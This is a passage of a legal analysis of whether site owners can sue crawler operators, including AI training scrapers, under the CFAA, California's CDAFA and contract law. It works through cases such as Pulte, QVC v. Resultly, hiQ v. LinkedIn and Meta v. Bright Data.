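The trial judge had faulted Pulte for not alleging that the union knew its messages would harm the company's computers. On appeal, Judge Cook thought this was too strict. Pulte had to allege that the union acted with a "conscious purpose of causing damage", but a defendant can have that purpose without foreseeing every consequence.

Cook inferred the purpose from five allegations. Pulte alleged that the union told its members to send thousands of emails to three executives, that many of the emails came from the union's own server, that the union urged members to "fight back", that it used an auto-dialler to make more calls, and that some of the messages contained threats and obscenities. Pulte's inbox limit was unusual, but Cook found it plausible that the union understood that so many messages would slow the company down. The union replied that it was only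 trying to organise Pulte's workers, but Cook pointed out that it had aimed the messages at executives and sales offices rather than at anyone it could recruit.

The claims under clauses (B) and (C) failed because Pulte let anyone call or email it without a password. Cook compared its systems to "an unprotected website" and read "without authorization" to mean having no right to use the computer at all. Pulte objected to the number, frequency and content of the messages, but never alleged that one call or email on its own would have been unauthorised. At most, she wrote, the union had exceeded its authorised access, which clauses (B) and (C) do not cover. By the same reasoning, a crawler that may request one page does not lose its authorisation by requesting a million. The Ninth Circuit took up the separate question of whether an owner can withdraw permission to visit public pages in *hiQ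 v. LinkedIn*.

The judges were ruling on a motion to dismiss, so they did not find that the union had broken the law. They also upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction, but only because Pulte had not met a federal requirement to try to negotiate in labour disputes. That part of the ruling is not relevant to crawlers.

### A crawler that needed the site to work

Most of Cook's five facts show hostility, which the operator of a crawler usually lacks. Resultly, the defendant in the QVC case, was a start-up whose app listed products from hundreds of retailers' websites. It began crawling the site of QVC, a television and online retailer, in May 2014. On 9 and 11 May QVC's servers overloaded, and customers could not view or buy products for many hours. QVC alleged that the crawler had sent up to 36,000 requests a minute and at one point made up about 30% of its worldwide traffic. It put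 its lost sales at about $2 million. Ilya Beyrak, Resultly's founder, testified that the company's one server could probably send no more than 10,000 to 20,000 requests a minute. QVC restored the site by blocking Resultly's addresses. When QVC later wrote to complain, Resultly immediately agreed to stop crawling.

QVC sued under the transmission clause and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Resultly selling its assets, including its code. Beetlestone refused in March 2015 because the evidence did not suggest that Resultly had intended any damage. Resultly earned a commission when its users bought something from QVC, so an outage cost it money. Its crawler sent each request as soon as the previous one was answered, and would have waited longer if QVC's robots.txt file had specified a delay. QVC had not set one because it wanted search engines to crawl quickly. Beyrak replied that the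 file can set a different delay for each crawler, and QVC offered no evidence to the contrary. Beetlestone wrote that Resultly's conduct might have been negligent or reckless, but the transmission clause requires intent.

QVC then amended its complaint to add claims under clauses (B) and (C), alleging that Resultly had probably received error messages early in the crawl but kept crawling. Ruling on motions to dismiss in *QVC, Inc. v. Resultly, LLC, et al* (Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2016), Beetlestone again rejected the transmission claim because of Resultly's commercial incentives. But she allowed the claims under (B) and (C) to proceed. QVC had plausibly alleged that Resultly was on notice of terms in QVC's marketing programme that prohibited crawling, and she thought this could make its access unauthorised. The outcome was the opposite of that in Pulte, where the transmission claim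 survived but the access claims failed.

Beetlestone dismissed QVC's trespass claim under Pennsylvania law, noting that QVC had not alleged that Resultly refused to stop when asked. She also rejected QVC's negligence claim, declining to impose a duty of care on companies that crawl websites, partly because a site owner can easily publish a crawl rate or a ban in robots.txt. That reasoning is less convincing now that so many crawlers ignore robots.txt.

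### What could show intent in an AI company

An AI company gathering text for training has a weaker version of Resultly's defence. It needs the server to work while it copies the pages, but it earns nothing from the site's visitors and loses little if the site stays down afterwards. A judge might therefore be less ready to assume that the company would have stopped if it had known it was overloading the server.

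Cook required that the defendant's purpose be to cause damage. Beetlestone wrote in her 2016 opinion that it would be enough for a defendant to intend an activity that it knew would impair the computer, even if it had another aim and expected the impairment to be temporary. She relied on *United States v. Carlson* (2006), a criminal case about a man who sent thousands of emails to journalists and members of the Philadelphia Phillies baseball team. Carlson denied wanting to damage anyone's account but admitted he had believed the recipients would be unable to reach their email for a few minutes. The Third Circuit upheld his conviction. Under Beetlestone's test, an AI company that knows its crawler is taking a catalogue offline and keeps going has the necessary intent, though under Cook's it could still argue that the outage was a side effect it accepted but did not want.

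A high request rate is unlikely to prove knowledge, since an operator can say it assumed the site could cope. Disguising the crawler doesn't prove much either. QVC alleged that Resultly had made its requests look like those of individual users, and Beetlestone held that this suggested Resultly wanted to hide its identity, not to impair the site. The same would probably be true of crawlers that switch addresses whenever an owner blocks them, as the ones at UNC did.

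Repeated notice would be much stronger evidence. A library could send the company the time of each outage and the matching log entries, and explain that readers could not use the catalogue. If the crawler came back at the same rate and the catalogue failed again, the company could no longer say it had assumed the site could handle the traffic. Cook did not include the request to stop among her five facts, but Pulte could rely on the union's own words. A library would probably need the letters, and it can send them only if it knows who runs the crawler.

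Traffic that continues after a crash is more ambiguous. The program may repeat failed requests automatically without anyone at the company noticing, which looks more like recklessness than intent. The company's records could show which it was, because they should include the errors the crawler received, whether it then slowed down, and whether an engineer read the reports. But a plaintiff normally gets those records only after surviving a motion to dismiss, and QVC's transmission claim failed despite its allegation about error messages. Clause (B) fits this conduct better because it requires only recklessness, but the owner must also show that the access was unauthorised.

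### Investigation costs after Van Buren

The Supreme Court complicated the meaning of loss in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database. To support its narrow reading of the offence, the Court said that the definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms", such as corrupted files. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit took this to mean that a CFAA plaintiff must show technological harm. At least one trial judge in California has since refused to count the cost of an internal investigation as loss.

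In January 2026, the Tenth Circuit rejected that reading in *Moxie Pest Control (Utah), LLC v. Nielsen*. An executive at Aptive, a pest-control company, had paid a man to join its rival Moxie and hand over his login, which the executive used to copy confidential sales records. Moxie spent more than $5,000 investigating but alleged no harm to its computers. The trial judge dismissed its CFAA claim, but the Tenth Circuit reinstated it. Judge Moritz reasoned that *Van Buren* was about which conduct violates the statute, not which costs a victim can count after a violation. She added that most CFAA offences do not require damage to a computer, and that three other federal appeals courts had already counted investigation costs as loss.

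Under the limit Moritz set, a victim can count the cost of finding out who got in and how, but not the cost of finding out how a competitor used the information. A library in the Tenth Circuit could therefore count the hours its staff spent tracing a crawler to its operator, but probably not the hours they spent testing whether a chatbot had learned from its pages. McCarthy's *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* describes a growing division among the circuits on this question. This division matters less for overloads than for most scraping, because an outage is a technological harm on any reading. *Moxie* does not help an owner whose server kept working normally, since all three clauses of section 1030(a)(5) still require damage.

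### California's law on disrupting computer services

A California statute fits an overload more closely. Under section 502(c)(5) of the Penal Code, part of the CDAFA, anyone who "knowingly and without permission disrupts or causes the disruption of computer services", or denies those services to an authorised user, commits an offence. Some neighbouring paragraphs in the California Code (2024) apply only to a person who "knowingly accesses" a computer, but (c)(5) does not mention access.

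That omission mattered in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013). Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, had refused to give up the passwords that controlled its network. He argued that (c)(5) did not apply to an employee who was allowed to use the system. The court disagreed and upheld his conviction. He had been sentenced to four years in prison and ordered to pay more than $1.4 million in restitution.

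The ruling helps site owners with the problem that defeated Pulte's access claim, because permission to request pages from a public catalogue does not include permission to disable it. Section 502(c)(5) also requires knowledge, whereas the CFAA's transmission clause requires intent, so the section suits a claim against an operator that continued after receiving warnings. An operator could still argue that it knew about the requests but not the disruption.

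Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* notes that the CDAFA provides a civil remedy as well as criminal penalties. An owner or lessee who suffers damage or loss can sue for compensation and an injunction without having to show $5,000 in losses, and the court may award legal fees. Covering lessees should help the many sites that rent their servers. An institution in another state, such as UNC, would first have to persuade a court that California's law applied.

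No court appears to have applied section 1030(a)(5) or section 502(c)(5) to a crawler that overloaded a site while collecting material for AI. *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) concerned an AI browsing tool, and the appeals court decided it on whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, not on any overload. *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (2025) reports that X Corp. tried to add CFAA and CDAFA claims to a suit that already alleged server impairment, but the defendant scrapes data for many kinds of customer. QVC's case remains the closest, but QVC could identify the company involved and had an estimated $2 million in lost sales. A library whose catalogue fails under requests from thousands of home internet addresses usually can't identify who sent them and has no comparable lost sales.

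## hiQ v. LinkedIn: whether collecting public pages is unauthorised access

The two offences in section 1030(a)(5) that do not require intended damage apply only to someone who accessed a computer "without authorization". The CFAA's broadest offence, section 1030(a)(2)(C), uses the same phrase. It covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. Every crawler obtains information, so if an owner could make a visit unauthorised just by objecting to it, most unwelcome scraping would be a federal crime, whether or not it slowed a server. The statute does not define the phrase, and judges have disagreed about whether it can apply to a page that anyone can open.

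### Permission that an owner takes back

Much of the argument has taken place in the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal trial courts in California and eight other western states. In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), an employee had emailed his employer's documents to himself while he still had a valid login. The court held that he had authorisation because the employer had not withdrawn its permission. It added that someone who uses a computer after the employer has withdrawn permission acts without authorisation.

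Four years later Judge Breyer, a trial judge in California, applied that second point to a website in *Craigslist Inc. v. 3Taps Inc* (2013). According to Craigslist, which publishes classified advertisements, 3Taps copied every advertisement as it appeared, sold other companies access to the copies, and ran a site that nearly replicated the original. Craigslist wrote to 3Taps that it could no longer use the site "for any reason" and blocked its network addresses. 3Taps kept using the site through other addresses and proxy servers.

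3Taps argued that Craigslist had authorised everyone to read its advertisements by publishing them. Breyer agreed, but held that Craigslist could withdraw that permission from individual visitors. He noted that Congress had limited another offence in section 1030 to "nonpublic" government computers and had written an exception for publicly accessible systems into a similar law, the Stored Communications Act, but had done neither in section 1030(a)(2)(C). 3Taps also relied on *Pulte*, where the Sixth Circuit had compared the builder's phones and inboxes to an unprotected website. Breyer replied that Pulte had never claimed to have withdrawn the union's permission, so the Sixth Circuit had not considered whether an owner could do so.

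He had already rejected Craigslist's attempt to base a CFAA claim on its terms of use, which hardly anyone reads and which an owner can change at any time. He thought a ban was fairer to enforce because a banned visitor only has to stay away. 3Taps plainly knew about the ban because it had to get round the block.

Techdirt's *Unfortunate Ruling Says Changing Your IP Address Can Be 'Unauthorized Access'* objected that an IP address block is barely a barrier, because it delays a visitor by only a few seconds. It also accused Breyer of confusing two elements of the offence. Knowing that the owner objects may show that a visitor acted intentionally, but the access must first be unauthorised. The second objection is stronger, because nearly everything Breyer relied on concerned what 3Taps knew, though he was ruling only on a motion to dismiss.

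The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result on fuller evidence in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as Facebook v. Power Ventures. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it began a promotion that, with users' consent, sent invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter demanding that Power stop and then blocked its IP address, and Power switched to other addresses.

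The trial court had found Power liable on summary judgment for the whole campaign. The Ninth Circuit upheld this only for what Power did after the letter arrived, since until then Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough. Judge Graber compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown him out, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to come back. The facts were unusually clear, because Power admitted it had taken data without Facebook's permission, and its chief executive had predicted in an email that Facebook would try to block it.

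Graber limited CFAA liability in two ways that matter for crawlers. Neither breaking a site's terms of use nor getting round an address block is enough to make someone liable. She pointed out that a blocked visitor receives no explanation and might blame a flatmate or colleague who shares the address. Power was therefore liable mainly because of the letter. In another footnote, she left open whether websites are "presumptively open to all comers" until the owner expressly says otherwise.

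### Van Buren's gates

In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the other half of the offence, "exceeds authorized access". A police sergeant had a valid login to a licence-plate database, but department policy forbade him to use it for private purposes. The government argued that he exceeded his authorised access by breaking the policy. The Congressional Research Service explains that this reading would have made the limits of access depend on any restriction in a contract, a workplace policy or a website's terms. The Court rejected it, partly because it would turn millions of ordinary computer users into criminals. A person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they were entitled to see.

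Justice Barrett's opinion described the test for both halves of the offence as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted by SCOTUSblog), meaning that someone either can or cannot enter a system, or a part of it. In footnote 8, the Court declined to decide whether only technological limits count as gates, or also limits "contained in contracts or policies". Footnote 9 seems to support the technological reading, since it links authorisation to authentication, the checking of a user's credentials. A commentator in Lawfare was disappointed that the two notes did not give a clearer answer.

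EFF, a digital-rights group that had campaigned for a technological test of unauthorised access, pointed out that the Court had neither adopted nor rejected one. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* found it uncertain whether a cease-and-desist letter could close a "gate" in the Court's metaphor, but predicted that courts would read the metaphor narrowly. The uncertainty mattered to LinkedIn, which had sent hiQ such a letter and had an appeal pending at the Supreme Court.

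### LinkedIn's letter and hiQ's injunction

hiQ Labs, founded in 2012, sold employers two products based on public LinkedIn profiles. Keeper predicted which employees were likely to leave, and Skill Mapper summarised what a workforce could do. The company collected the profiles with bots, which LinkedIn prohibited in its robots.txt file and user agreement. LinkedIn was blocking about 95 million automated attempts to scrape its site every day.

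On 23 May 2017 LinkedIn wrote to hiQ demanding that it stop, and warned that any further access would violate the CFAA, section 1201, section 502 of California's Penal Code and the law of trespass. hiQ sued first. On appeal, it mainly claimed that LinkedIn had wrongfully interfered with its contracts with customers such as eBay and Capital One. LinkedIn raised the CFAA as a defence, arguing that state law could not give a company the right to do what a federal statute prohibited.

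In August 2017, Judge Chen granted hiQ a preliminary injunction in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. Linkedin Corporation*. He ordered LinkedIn to withdraw the letter, remove any technical barriers to hiQ's collection of public profiles, and put up no new ones. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in September 2019. In 2021 the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Van Buren*, without ruling on scraping.

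The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in April 2022. Because hiQ seemed likely to go out of business without the profiles, and LinkedIn faced much less serious harm, hiQ had only to raise "serious questions going to the merits", not show that it would probably win. The judges decided only that hiQ's argument was good enough to keep the injunction in place, although the ruling is often cited as establishing that scraping public pages is legal. The case has been influential because some of the judges' language went further than their decision.

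### Why a public profile has no gate

In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, Berzon (2022) reasoned that the word "authorization" suggests a system that people normally need permission to enter. If everyone may enter, she reasoned, turning one visitor away is better described as a ban. She found support in the statute's history. In 1984 a House committee had compared the offence to "breaking and entering", and the first version of the Act covered only certain government, financial and national-security computers, none of them open to the public. When Congress extended the offence to other computers in 1996, a Senate committee said the aim was to protect privacy and confidentiality.

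Berzon then divided computers into three kinds: those open to the public with no permission needed, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. She reasoned that *Van Buren*'s gates exist only on the second and third kinds, and that a public website has "no gates to lift or lower in the first place". She concluded that visiting public pages is likely not access without authorisation.

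This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *3Taps*, although both judges relied on much the same material. Breyer had treated the word "nonpublic" in the neighbouring offence as a sign that Congress knew how to exempt public sites and had chosen not to. Berzon concluded from the Senate report that Congress had added the word so that someone allowed to use an agency's public website could still be convicted of entering its private computers. Breyer had contrasted the CFAA with the Stored Communications Act, while Berzon thought the two were similar enough that courts should interpret them the same way. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, she also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, whereas Breyer had thought the statute was clear.

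She distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook's data was behind a username and password, while anyone with a browser could see the profiles hiQ collected. On this view, a letter can revoke permission only if the site required permission in the first place.

Judge Berzon wrote that state-law trespass claims "may still be available" to site owners, and suggested in a footnote that scraping beyond the owner's consent might be a trespass "at least when it causes demonstrable harm". She cited *eBay* and *Hamidi* on opposite sides of that question and did not decide it. LinkedIn had not pursued its trespass claim on appeal or alleged that hiQ caused any technological harm, so the most cited decision on scraping does not concern an overloaded server.

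### Fake accounts, a consent judgment and $500,000

hiQ's business failed despite the injunction. Investors and customers stayed away during the appeal, all of hiQ's employees left, and the company was dormant by 2019. In spring 2021, LinkedIn's claims for breach of contract, trespass and misappropriation survived hiQ's motion to dismiss, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can* (2022) recounts. Chen dissolved the injunction on 1 August 2022 because hiQ no longer had a business to protect.

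*hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), Chen's summary-judgment order, describes evidence that hiQ had worked hard to avoid LinkedIn's defences. Since May 2014 hiQ had varied the timing of its requests, imitated human visitors and used companies that supplied large numbers of network addresses. In early 2017 LinkedIn's general defences were still stopping at least 99% of hiQ's attempts. hiQ also paid contractors, whom it called "turkers", to check profiles while logged in. When LinkedIn restricted their accounts, hiQ told them to create fake ones.

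Chen gave LinkedIn judgment on its contract claim only over the fake accounts and left liability for the scraping to a trial. The order was narrower than Ropes & Gray's account, which describes LinkedIn as having won the claim. Chen held that the user agreement, which hiQ had accepted when it bought advertising and subscriptions, clearly prohibited scraping and that hiQ had broken it. But LinkedIn staff had suspected the scraping as early as October 2014, and some had attended hiQ's conferences and received awards there. A jury might therefore decide that LinkedIn had given up its right to object, or had led hiQ to believe it didn't mind.

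hiQ also used the 2014 emails to argue that LinkedIn had brought its CFAA claim too late, because the two-year limit can run from when an owner should have discovered the damage. Chen left this for trial as well, because it was unclear whether those employees had a duty to report what they suspected. An owner who notices a crawler and does nothing for years may therefore weaken both claims.

hiQ's interference claim, on which the Ninth Circuit had upheld the injunction, failed. California law protects statements made in anticipation of litigation, and Chen found that all the damages hiQ claimed came from LinkedIn's letter. The protection applies if the sender is seriously and in good faith considering a lawsuit, whatever its commercial motives. That should reassure a library whose lawyers want to send a crawler's operator a warning.

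The parties settled in December 2022. In the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated access to LinkedIn, whether logged in or not, and agreed to delete its code and LinkedIn data. It also conceded liability for trespass and agreed that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA and section 502. According to Proskauer, the court approved the judgment on 8 December.

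ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) notes that those concessions are not precedent, because the parties agreed to them and no judge decided the points. hiQ also had little reason to hold out, since it had no staff or customers. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say About* argues that the trend towards open access to public data survived the settlement. The firm had represented hiQ, but it is right that nothing Chen decided contradicts Berzon's reading of the CFAA.

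### Logins, address blocks, rate limits and bot tests

Most sites that have trouble with crawlers are public but defended in some way. Berzon wrote that a visitor violates the CFAA by circumventing "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions", and her examples were usernames and passwords. Other defences vary in how closely they resemble a password.

A login is the clearest form of access restriction. Under *Power Ventures*, using someone else's credentials after the site's owner has withdrawn permission violates the Act. This seems to apply even when accounts are free and easy to get, since more than 130 million people had one at Facebook. An AI company whose crawler signs in with fake identities, as hiQ's contractors did, therefore takes a much greater risk than one whose crawler reads only what a signed-out visitor can see.

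Blocking a crawler's IP address probably doesn't make its later access unauthorised in the Ninth Circuit. Judge Graber had already said that evading such a block is not enough by itself. In *3Taps*, Judge Breyer found a block combined with a cease-and-desist letter sufficient, but the same combination did not persuade Judge Berzon in *hiQ*. She described LinkedIn's systems for slowing and blocking suspicious addresses and still treated the profiles as open to all. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit are free to follow Breyer. In the QVC case, Judge Beetlestone thought that notice of a ban on crawling could make access unauthorised, but she wrote before *Van Buren*.

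A rate limit looks more like a general rule because it applies to every visitor. But it controls how fast someone may read, not whether they may enter, so it does not fit well with a gates-up-or-down test. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning about the number of calls in *Pulte* supports the same conclusion. When Reddit accused Anthropic in 2025 of bypassing its request limits, the claims Ropes & Gray describe were in contract and common law.

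Bot tests are the hardest to classify. They are technological barriers that block any visitor who fails, so an owner can argue that they are gates even on the strictest reading of footnote 8. A scraper can answer that these tests check whether visitors are human, not whether they have the owner's permission, and that the general public still gets in without credentials. The scraper probably has the better argument under *hiQ*, because Berzon was concerned with sites that keep the public out. But *Van Buren* does not rule out the owner's reading, and another appeals court could adopt it.

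Recent litigation has not settled whether collecting public pages is unauthorised access. In March 2026 Judge Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win a CFAA claim over Perplexity's shopping agent, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the resulting restrictions because of a separate question about who had accessed the site. Technology & Marketing Law Blog reports that several large platforms have turned to section 1201 of the DMCA to reopen the question in *hiQ*, which suggests that they expect little from the CFAA.

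The owner of an overloaded server could also argue that "without authorization" has a wider meaning in section 1030(a)(5) than in the offence of obtaining information, which was at issue in *hiQ*. Berzon relied on Congress's wish to keep information private, whereas section 1030(a)(5) protects the availability of computers, which can matter just as much on a public site. But courts usually give a phrase the same meaning throughout a statute, and lenity would again favour the defendant.

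### Open access and the owner's objections

Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Rejects LinkedIn Efforts to Block Web Scraping* describes Chen's concern that LinkedIn's reading would let a website withdraw anyone's permission at any time and for any reason. Under that reading, a site could expose search engines and academic researchers, who also rely on automated collection, to criminal liability by sending them a letter. The Ninth Circuit feared "information monopolies" if companies could decide who may use public data that they do not own. The evidence in *hiQ* supports that fear. Shortly before LinkedIn sent its letter, while it was developing a rival to Skill Mapper, one of its marketing directors wrote that she was "a big fan" of "knocking out the competition".

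Site owners answer that they need some way to exclude an abusive visitor without excluding everyone. LinkedIn argued that the injunction would force companies to choose between leaving their servers open to attack and putting their pages behind passwords. It also argued that people who make a profile public have not agreed to let strangers collect it for every purpose, and Chen accepted that this argument had some merit. Breyer's point about notice is also strong, because ordinary readers do not use proxies to get around a ban sent to them in a personal letter, and a rule limited to such cases would threaten very few of them.

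On balance, the open-access reading seems better for a statute that punishes entry, because crawlers harm a library through the load they place on its servers, not by reading its catalogue. Under Breyer's rule, an operator that receives a letter and then sends one request an hour would be liable, while one that disables the site before any letter arrives might not be. But under the open-access reading, the surest way for a library to gain the CFAA's protection is to require a login, which would turn away some of the readers the catalogue is for.

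Even under Chen's injunction, LinkedIn could use "anti-bot measures" against harmful intrusions or attacks on its server. Berzon relied on this when she rejected the argument about denial-of-service attacks, and added that an order stopping a company from protecting even the public parts of its site would raise serious concerns. A library can therefore block a crawler to keep its catalogue running with little legal risk, though the CFAA may give it no claim if the crawler returns from a new address.

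## Meta v. Bright Data: when a website's terms bind a crawler

Even where the CFAA does not protect public pages, their owner may have set conditions for using them. A claim for breach of contract requires neither an impaired server nor unauthorised access. In California the plaintiff must prove that a contract existed, that it performed its own obligations or had an excuse for not doing so, that the defendant broke the contract, and that damage resulted. A site owner can usually prove its own performance. The other elements are harder to prove against a company that runs a crawler, because its staff may never have seen the terms, the terms may not cover what the crawler did, and the owner may be unable to calculate how much the traffic cost.

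### Agreement without a signature

Courts judge agreement by what people do, so terms generally bind someone who clicks "I agree" without reading them. Facebook requires slightly less of new users. Its sign-up page links to the terms and includes a notice that creating an account means accepting them, according to a footnote in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024).

Browsewrap terms don't require users to expressly agree, so the dispute is usually about notice. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause against people who had downloaded Netscape's software, because they would have had to scroll down the page to see the clause and had no reason to.

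A visitor who keeps returning to a website has a weaker argument that it never agreed to the terms. Register.com, which registered domain names, had to let the public look up its customers' contact details. Verio, a rival in website design, wrote a program that collected the details of new customers every day so it could sell to them. Each reply carried a notice that anyone submitting a query agreed not to use the data for mass marketing. Verio argued that it had never agreed, because the notice always arrived after the query.

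In *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.*, Leval (2004) compared Verio to someone who eats an apple at a roadside stand and sees the price only on the way out. That person may owe nothing for the first apple, but cannot return several times a day and keep eating for free. Verio admitted that it knew the terms but argued that it had rejected them, citing *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* (2000), where a California judge had found too little proof of agreement partly because visitors did not have to click anything. Leval disagreed, reasoning that a person who knows the conditions attached to a benefit and takes it anyway has accepted them, with or without a click.

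Register.com's contract with ICANN, the body that administers domain names, required it to allow marketing by post and telephone, and Register.com had broken that term. Leval held that Verio could not enforce a contract between two other parties and should have complained to ICANN. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Register.com was likely to win. A third judge on the panel, who died before the decision, had drafted an opinion in Verio's favor.

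A federal judge in California went a little further in *Cairo v. CrossMedia Services* (2005). According to Internet Library's summary, the plaintiff actually knew the terms, but the judge was also willing to infer knowledge from its robot's repeated visits. That inference is harder to draw against an AI company. Verio's program queried a limited number of registrars, while a crawler gathering training data may visit millions of sites, and its operator can plausibly deny having read the terms of any one of them. A letter enclosing the terms would make that denial much less plausible for later visits.

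### The accounts Bright Data held

Twenty years after the *Verio* decision, Judge Chen ruled for Bright Data, even though the company knew Meta's terms and had accepted them. Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells scraping tools, proxy connections and ready-made data. Meta pointed to one set of 615 million Instagram records on sale for $860,000.

Bright Data also had Facebook and Instagram accounts, which it said it used only for advertising. It conceded that Meta's terms bound it while it had the accounts. In November 2022 Meta emailed it, quoting the terms and giving it 48 hours to stop scraping. On 4 December Bright Data replied that it had closed its accounts and rejected the terms "in any context for any reason". It kept scraping, and the following month Meta sued it for breach of contract and for interfering with Meta's contracts with others. Both sides asked for summary judgment on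 the contract claim.

Chen found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Even with its own computer records and the power to demand documents from Bright Data, Meta could not identify any scraped data that only a logged-in user could have reached. Meta did show that Bright Data got past CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to tell people from bots. Chen thought this was different from getting past a password, since any human visitor could see the same pages.

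### What "use" meant in Meta's terms

The result therefore depended on whether the terms applied to logged-out scraping. They governed "your use" of Facebook and prohibited collecting data by automated means without permission. Chen concluded that a person "uses" Facebook only by having an account and being logged in. The terms described a personalised service paid for by advertising, and most of the promises they required, such as keeping a password private, made sense only for account holders. According to Facebook's own help pages, people needed an account to use it. The most damaging evidence was that the 2009 terms had expressly bound visitors "whether or not you are a registered member", and Meta had since removed those words.

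Meta responded that the ban on automated collection did not mention logging in, and that every visitor uses Facebook's physical infrastructure by sending a request to its servers. Chen accepted that the wording could support this reading. But Meta had written the contract and offered it on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and California courts interpret ambiguous terms in such contracts against the party that wrote them.

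Meta also relied on a clause against doing anything that could "overburden" its systems. A logged-out crawler that slowed Facebook down might not have broken that clause either, under Chen's reading of "use". He did not have to decide the point because the dispute was about collecting and selling data.

Meta argued that its ban on scraping still applied after Bright Data closed its accounts, because Facebook's terms said that certain sections would "remain in place". Chen read this clause as preserving Meta's rights over earlier breaches. Under Meta's reading, someone who had an account for a few minutes would be barred for life from scraping public data that everyone else could scrape. Instagram's terms had no such clause. Because there was no breach, Meta could not recover damages, and Chen gave Bright Data judgment on the contract claim.

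The ruling does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed it. Atkins (2024), in *Meta Drops Data Scraping Fight Against Israeli Co*, reports that Meta dropped its remaining claim that February and gave up its right to appeal. McCarthy (2024), in *Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data*, had a hunch that Meta feared its arguments would be used against it when it scraped other companies' sites to train AI. Meta may simply have thought it would lose.

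### Terms for visitors without an account

Meta later changed its terms to ban automated collection "regardless of whether" it happens while logged in to a Facebook account, in wording quoted by Social Media Today. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in platforms' terms, shows a more recent version with the same words and a reference to separate terms for automated collection.

This deals with Chen's reading of "use", but not with whether a visitor agreed to the terms. A visitor who never sees the terms has not accepted them, however broadly they are written. Meta would have a good reply to a company in Bright Data's position, because it had emailed the terms to Bright Data's managers. Chen held only that Bright Data could not reject the contract retrospectively. On Leval's reasoning, a company that knows the terms also cannot reject them and keep taking the data, provided the terms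 apply to it. Register.com's notice was addressed to anyone who submitted a query, whereas Chen thought Meta's terms were addressed to account holders.

Terms for a public catalogue should therefore state that they apply to visitors without accounts, and should appear where a crawler's operator will see them, ideally in the replies the crawler receives. A numerical limit is also easier to enforce than a general ban on overloading. Ticketmaster's terms, for example, allowed at most 1,000 page requests in 24 hours and one request for a ticketing page every three seconds. Such a limit is also less likely to be preempted than a ban on copying. In May 2024, a judge dismissed part of X's claim against Bright Data on preemption grounds.

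Crawler operators have reason to keep their scraping separate from their accounts on a site. Chen treated Bright Data's advertising accounts as incidental because nothing linked them to the scraping, but in *hiQ* he found a breach of an agreement that plainly banned scraping. If an operator receives a letter quoting a site's terms, closing its account may not end the matter, depending on what the terms cover.

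### What an overload costs

Contract damages are meant to put the owner where it would have been if the crawler's operator had kept its promise. After an overload, they could cover extra bandwidth, staff time spent restoring the service, lost sales, and possibly the cost of defences. In *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. Prestige Entertainment, Inc.* (2018), Ticketmaster sued resellers who had allegedly used bots to place at least 313,528 orders through 9,047 accounts. Judge Wright allowed its contract claim to proceed based on infrastructure costs, lost goodwill and the cost of deterring bots. Under *Hamidi*, spending on precautions cannot by itself establish a trespass, so contract may be the better claim for an owner whose main expense was a firewall. But Wright was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Ticketmaster had not yet had to prove any of those losses.

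Financial loss is hard to prove because a request adds almost nothing to the cost of a server the owner has already paid for. eBay had this problem with Bidder's Edge. But in *Verio*, Leval accepted Register.com's inability to calculate the value of the customers it was losing as a reason for an injunction, since money could not reliably make up for the loss. An owner who mainly wants the traffic to stop may therefore do better to ask for an injunction than for damages.

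X, formerly Twitter, has had trouble proving its losses. It sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that had scraped its posts, and lost in March 2024. The losses it claimed came mostly from advertisers' reactions to the group's reports, not from the scraping. X appealed (Proskauer, 2024).

### A price per million posts

That November X added to its terms a fixed charge for scraping, which lawyers call liquidated damages. ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages for High-Volume Post Access* records the charge as $15,000 for every million posts when someone breaks the terms by accessing more than a million in 24 hours. That is 1.5 cents a post, starting at an average of about twelve posts a second. Anyone who knowingly helps is liable too. X would have to prove the breach and the number of posts, but not its losses. The Knight Institute (2024), which defends free speech and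 opposed the change, thought X was responding to its defeat in the case about the research group. The clause itself, quoted in Telman's *Twitter's New Liquidated Damages Clause* (2024), refers to protecting "our system resources".

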